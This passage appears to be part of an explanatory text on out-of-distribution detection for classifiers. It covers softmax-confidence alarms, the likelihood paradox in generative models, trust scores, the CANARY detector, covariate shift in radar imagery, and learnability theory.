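The nine rounds of KataGo training are a reason for caution, because each round fixed the latest attack and a new adversary still won. But a language model's training ends, and engineers can then have people compare the final policy's answers with those of earlier versions. These comparisons measure the quality of the answers the search found, and they do not rely on the reward model's scores.

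## Alarms for unfamiliar inputs, and what they miss

A classifier in a hospital has to answer each new X-ray as it arrives, so people can't check those answers before its release. Engineers would therefore like a second system that warns when an answer shouldn't be trusted. *Out-of-distribution detection* methods try to flag inputs unlike the training data. They compute a score for every input, flag the input if its score is on the wrong side of a threshold, and usually pass flagged inputs to a person.

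### Low confidence as an alarm

The simplest alarm flags any input for which the classifier's own softmax confidence is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their MNIST network gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it usually gave real digits even higher confidence, so a high enough threshold could still separate most of the noise from most of the digits.

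They measured this separation by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia studies. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. The last two rows of the table are for a network that labels each word in a newspaper as a noun, verb or other part of speech.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on them |
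|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |
| MNIST | Other handwritten characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Blog posts | 61% | 93% |

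AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working alarm needs one. The other standard measure sets the threshold so that the alarm accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The 5% it flags are false alarms. The measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the alarm also accepts, which are missed warnings. Researchers call this share the false positive rate because "positive" here means familiar. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which widens the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images, and reported that ODIN cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%.

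An alarm with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95% means that a threshold accepting 95% of familiar inputs also accepts about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones.

Even an excellent alarm gives mostly false warnings when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are unfamiliar, and the alarm misses 4.3% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. It flags about 96 unfamiliar images and 4,995 familiar ones, so about 2% of its warnings are correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report a measure that is roughly the average share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar. In one test, where 4.5% of news stories were on unfamiliar subjects, the AUROC was 92% but this measure was only 56%.

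### Higher likelihood for images the model has never seen

Softmax confidence does not measure how close an input is to the training data, so a more direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to model that data. Many *generative models* assign each image a *likelihood*, the model's probability density at that image. Christopher Bishop suggested in 1994 that a classifier should decline to answer where the density is low. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether modern generative models give unfamiliar images a low density.

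They trained Glow, a generative model, on one data set and computed likelihoods for images from another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of coordinates, so lower values mean higher likelihood.

| Trained on | Own training images | Own test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
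| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The model trained on animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training images. The house numbers scored 1.075 bits per coordinate higher than the CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 coordinates, that is about 3,300 bits, or a density about 10<sup>994</sup> times higher. An alarm that flagged low likelihood would have accepted the house numbers and flagged the animals and vehicles.

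Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

Glow converts an image *x* into a list *z* of the same length by an invertible function, and training makes the lists follow a bell curve. The likelihood then has two parts:

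ln p(*x*) = ln p(*z*) + ln(the factor by which the function stretches the space around *x*).

For house numbers, the first part was slightly lower than for the training images, as it should be, but the second part, the stretching, was much higher. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a version with the same stretching for every image. House numbers still had the higher likelihood, so the stretching could not fully explain it.

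Their own explanation uses the variances of the two data sets. If both have the same mean, then in one dimension

average ln p(unfamiliar) − average ln p(familiar) ≈ ½ × curvature × (unfamiliar variance − familiar variance).

The curvature of ln p is negative around a peak. House numbers have nearly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, with total pixel variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1. The formula multiplies the curvature by the difference in variance, house numbers minus CIFAR-10. Both are negative, so the resulting difference in log-likelihood is positive, and house numbers score higher because they lie closer to the peak. Consistent with this, moving the pixels of any image towards mid-grey raised its likelihood. The formula is a crude approximation that is accurate only near the mean, and it guarantees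 the sign of the difference only for the version of the model with constant stretching.

### High density in a thin region

The model never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them a high density. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by the difference between density and probability. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so if a region is thin enough, the model almost never generates an image from it, even when its density is enormous.

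Their example is a model of points in three dimensions with two clusters. The familiar cluster is a thin sheet, with a spread of σ in two directions and a tiny spread of ε in the third. The unfamiliar cluster is a thin thread, with a spread of σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The model gives the thread only a small probability δ, but the density is higher at the thread's centre than at the sheet's whenever ε is less than about σδ.

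Suppose σ is 1, δ is one in a million and ε is one in a billion. The thread then has 1,000 times the density of the sheet but only a billionth of its volume. Only one in a million of the model's samples comes from the thread, so the samples look almost perfect. Each further dimension that the unfamiliar data lack shrinks the thread's volume by another factor of σ/ε.

This also explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood. If the unfamiliar images varied along more dimensions than the training images, a high density on them would fill a large volume, and the model would often generate such images. Dimension alone does not explain why the high density falls on house numbers rather than on other simple images. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier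 findings that models like Glow mainly learn how neighbouring pixels are related, and that house numbers share some of these relations with photographs.

Their alarm accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high. The usual estimators of this dimension need nearby data points, which nobody has for unfamiliar images, so the alarm estimates it from the generative model itself. One version uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The model computes the corrections it would make to slightly noisy copies of the image. These corrections are roughly perpendicular to the model's manifold, so the number of independent directions among them estimates the gap between the dimension of the full image space and that of the manifold.

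They report that the alarm matches or beats the best alarms built on the same generative models. Schulte and Rügamer's doubts about comparing estimates of dimension apply less here, because the alarm only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, which researchers can test directly. The argument linking dimension to volume is heuristic, though. The alarm would also still miss an unfamiliar image that is as complex as the training images and has a high likelihood.

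### Distance to the other classes

An alarm can also measure distances to labelled examples, without estimating a density over the whole input space. The *trust score* of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first removes from each class a chosen fraction of training points in sparse regions, which may be outliers. It is then

trust score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one ÷ distance to the predicted class.

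If an image is at distance 2 from the 3s and 6 from the 7s, the nearest other class, a digit classifier that labels it "3" gets a score of 6/2, or 3. If the classifier labels it "7", the score is 2/6, or one third, which is a warning that the image is closer to another class in the training data. For an input very far from all the data, the distances are nearly equal and the score is close to 1, so a threshold above 1 would flag it. The softmax confidence of a ReLU network, by contrast, usually approaches 100% for such inputs.

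Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee about when a classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal one, which always picks the most probable label. They assume that a point is more likely to belong to class *i* than to class *j* whenever its distance to *i* is less than 1 − γ times its distance to *j*. With γ = 0.2 and enough training data, the classifier almost certainly disagrees with the optimal one where the score is clearly below 0.8 and agrees with it where the score is clearly above 1.25. The guarantee doesn't cover scores in between. It also doesn't ensure that the label is correct, because even the optimal classifier makes mistakes where the classes overlap.

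The number of examples needed depends on the intrinsic dimension *d*, not the number of pixels, even if the data lie only near a manifold, but it can still be enormous. One term in the bound on the estimation error shrinks as *n*<sup>−1/(2*d*)</sup> with *n* examples, so for *d* = 13, halving that term takes 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million, times as many examples. Off the manifold, the guarantee also depends entirely on the assumption that the nearest class is the most probable one. This assumption held for the two parallel sheets in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, but it would be false for a blue 3 if ink colour dominated the distances.

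On five small data sets, the trust score distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the classifier's confidence did. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 it gave little or no improvement, even when it was computed from distances between the network's internal features. Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative.

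### CANARY

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) ask what distances can add to confidence. Their detector, CANARY, ranks a classifier's answers by how likely they are to be right when the images have changed but still belong to known classes. It is not designed to detect new classes.

Just before its final layer, an image classifier reduces each image to a list of features, 768 of them in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Confidence is a single number computed from these features, and its gradient is the direction in feature space in which it rises fastest. A small step at right angles to the gradient leaves confidence almost unchanged, and with 768 features there are 767 independent directions for such a step. The final layer can preserve information about these steps, since it computes 1,000 class scores from the 768 features, but reducing the scores to one confidence value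 loses it.

Most of these directions may have nothing to do with errors, so Shin and Kim compared many ways of measuring how unusual an image's features are. Measuring an image's distance from its predicted class, rather than from all classes together, improved the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence. They conclude that confidence already reflects most of the differences between classes, and that an alarm should use the part of the features that those differences do not dominate.

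CANARY finds this part by principal component analysis on the features of correctly classified training images. It subtracts the mean and removes the 512 main directions of variation, leaving a *residual* with 256 dimensions in ViT-B/16. The detector then measures the distance *r* from the new image's residual to the 100th-nearest residual among training images of the predicted class. Like the geometry markers of Chou and colleagues, *r* is measured in feature space, not input space.

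Distance and confidence have different units, so CANARY converts both to percentiles using correctly classified validation images. Let s<sub>r</sub> be the share of these images with a larger distance, and s<sub>m</sub> the share with no more confidence than the new image. The combined score is

S = w × ln s<sub>m</sub> + (1 − w) × ln s<sub>r</sub>,

where *w* is a weight chosen on validation data. Suppose an image has middling confidence, with s<sub>m</sub> = 0.5, but a larger distance than 99% of the validation images, so s<sub>r</sub> = 0.01. With w = 0.8, it ranks as low as an image of ordinary distance whose confidence is at the 19th percentile. With w = 0.95, the equivalent is the 41st percentile.

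### How much CANARY adds

Shin and Kim compared CANARY with plain confidence on five networks and 77 altered versions of the ImageNet task, making 385 comparisons. Their main measure is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible thresholds, minus the average that a perfect ranking would achieve. By this measure, CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 comparisons. By AUROC it did so in 379, and the largest loss was 0.0002.

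The count overstates the evidence, because 375 of the 385 comparisons use artificial corruptions, with 15 types at five strengths each, and these are too closely related to count as independent tests. The gains were larger on natural shifts. ImageNet-A contains difficult real photographs, ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects such as drawings, and ObjectNet, a separate test outside the 385, contains independently collected photographs. Each cell gives the AUROC of confidence alone, then of CANARY.

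| Network | Weight *w* | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.684 / 0.687 | 0.827 / 0.829 | 0.822 / 0.822 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.554 / 0.556 | 0.824 / 0.831 | 0.810 / 0.812 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.669 / 0.680 | 0.820 / 0.839 | 0.794 / 0.809 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.698 / 0.712 | 0.837 / 0.852 | 0.818 / 0.826 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.624 / 0.640 | 0.813 / 0.841 | 0.802 / 0.820 |

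At its largest gain, 0.028, CANARY correctly orders about 84 out of 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, up from 81. It therefore still misses many confident mistakes. On ImageNet-A, the ranking for ResNet-50 is little better than guessing, with or without CANARY.

The gain from the detector depends mainly on how well confidence ranks mistakes below correct predictions on ordinary validation images. Shin and Kim tested this on two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version with the better ranking gained 0.08 percentage points on average, and the other gained 0.42. Researchers can therefore use validation data to estimate roughly how much the detector will help, but not how often the classifier will be wrong on new images.

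Other alarms sometimes beat CANARY. On ImageNet-R, fDBD, a detector based on distance to the decision boundary, had a higher AUROC for all five networks. But fDBD scored below plain confidence in most of the 385 comparisons, by as much as 0.066. The trust score matched or beat confidence by AUROC in only 17 comparisons and once fell 0.133 below it. A nearest-neighbour alarm designed to detect unfamiliar inputs averaged 0.494 on ViT-B/16, slightly worse than guessing. CANARY is unlikely to do worse than plain confidence, which matters to an engineer who does not know what the next shift will be. It also adds only about 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

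Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. The same limit applies to any alarm that uses only a network's features, because two inputs with the same features get the same score. For example, if a tank classifier's features record only brightness, the alarm would not flag a picture of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. CANARY is also untested on medical images and against deliberate attacks, and there is no proof of why it so rarely does worse than confidence.

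### Familiar classes that look unfamiliar

Researchers distinguish *semantic shift*, where inputs come from new classes, from *covariate shift*, where the classes are the same but the images look different. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) note that most alarms and benchmarks address only semantic shift. They cite Faruk Ahmed and Aaron Courville, who argue that this is the right focus because a good classifier should cope with covariate shift, but they reply that such classifiers do not seem to exist yet. Most benchmarks therefore don't test alarms on changes like a new hospital scanner, which are one of the main reasons for wanting an alarm.

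Rainey and colleagues trained 50 copies of a small image network to recognise ten types of military vehicle in radar images. The training images were simulations with heavy random noise added, which helped the networks recognise real radar images. They applied a nearest-neighbour alarm to the networks' features, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those in training. The table gives the range over the four copies they studied in detail.

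| Images | Flagged | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar viewing angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, seen from a higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of everyday objects | 100% | No correct class |
| Random noise | 100% | No correct class |

The alarm flagged the clean simulated images far more often than the real ones, although the networks classified the clean images better. These flags were correct in the sense that the clean images were unfamiliar, since none appeared in training. But a user who took each flag as a sign of a mistake would have discarded many correct answers.

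The alarm also missed many mistakes. The weakest of the four copies misclassified 417 of the 1,345 real images taken at similar angles, and the alarm accepted more than half of those 417. Its flags were still somewhat informative on these images, since all four copies were less accurate on flagged images than on accepted ones (52% against 76% for the weakest copy). Across the 50 copies, however, the share of images accepted correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of the four radar data sets, and that correlation was only 0.36.

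These results come from one network design and one published alarm, and only 114 images were taken from the higher angle. They still show that a classifier can be right about unfamiliar inputs, as nearest neighbours was between the parallel sheets. An alarm that measures only distance from the training data cannot separate those inputs from the ones the classifier gets wrong.

### Thresholds and test sets

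The radar experiment also shows a limit of setting thresholds on familiar data. The threshold fixed the false-alarm rate at about 1% for more images of the same kind, but that rate was almost no help in predicting how the alarm would handle images without noise. Like a held-out score, the rate is an average over data from the training source. The share of unfamiliar inputs that pass depends on where those inputs lie, so estimating it requires a sample of them.

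Researchers therefore borrow a sample from another data set. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with introducing this practice. Earlier work on deep classifiers had often used poor or private data, so borrowing standard data sets made alarms much easier to compare. But an alarm's measured performance depends heavily on the choice of sample. The same alarm on the same MNIST network has an AUROC of 99% when the unfamiliar inputs are uniform noise and 85% when they are printed characters.

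The choice of outside data matters even more if engineers use that data to build the alarm. For example, training on noise did not make Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network less confident about photographs of classrooms. A high score on one outside data set is evidence about that data set and similar ones.

### Learning an alarm from familiar data alone

An alarm that accepts only exact copies of training images would flag nearly every new image of a familiar kind, so a useful alarm must also accept some region around the training images. An unfamiliar source could produce all its inputs in that region. Whether an algorithm can learn a good alarm therefore depends on what we assume about the unfamiliar inputs.

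In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is learnable. They use the framework of *probably approximately correct* learning, in which a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, has a high probability of coming as close as desired to the best possible result. They derive a condition that any learnable case must meet, then use it to prove that in several scenarios no algorithm can succeed. They add that some assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice, and they give theoretical support for some existing alarms. A common assumption that makes detection easier is that familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap. Kamkari and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, because the task would otherwise be badly defined.

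In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the existing theory too pessimistic because alarms work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, where the same number of examples must be enough for every case considered, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the number may differ from case to case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases.

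Suppose the familiar examples are beads spaced evenly along a metre of wire, and an alarm flags every point that is farther from the nearest bead than half the gap between beads. If all unfamiliar points are more than a centimetre from the wire, about 50 beads are enough for the alarm to make no mistakes. If they may be as close as a millimetre, it takes about 500. Any given distance needs only a finite number of beads, but that number grows without limit as the distance shrinks. On a manifold with 13 dimensions, a distance ten times smaller would require about 10<sup>13</sup> times as many examples, and the distance cannot be determined from the familiar data.
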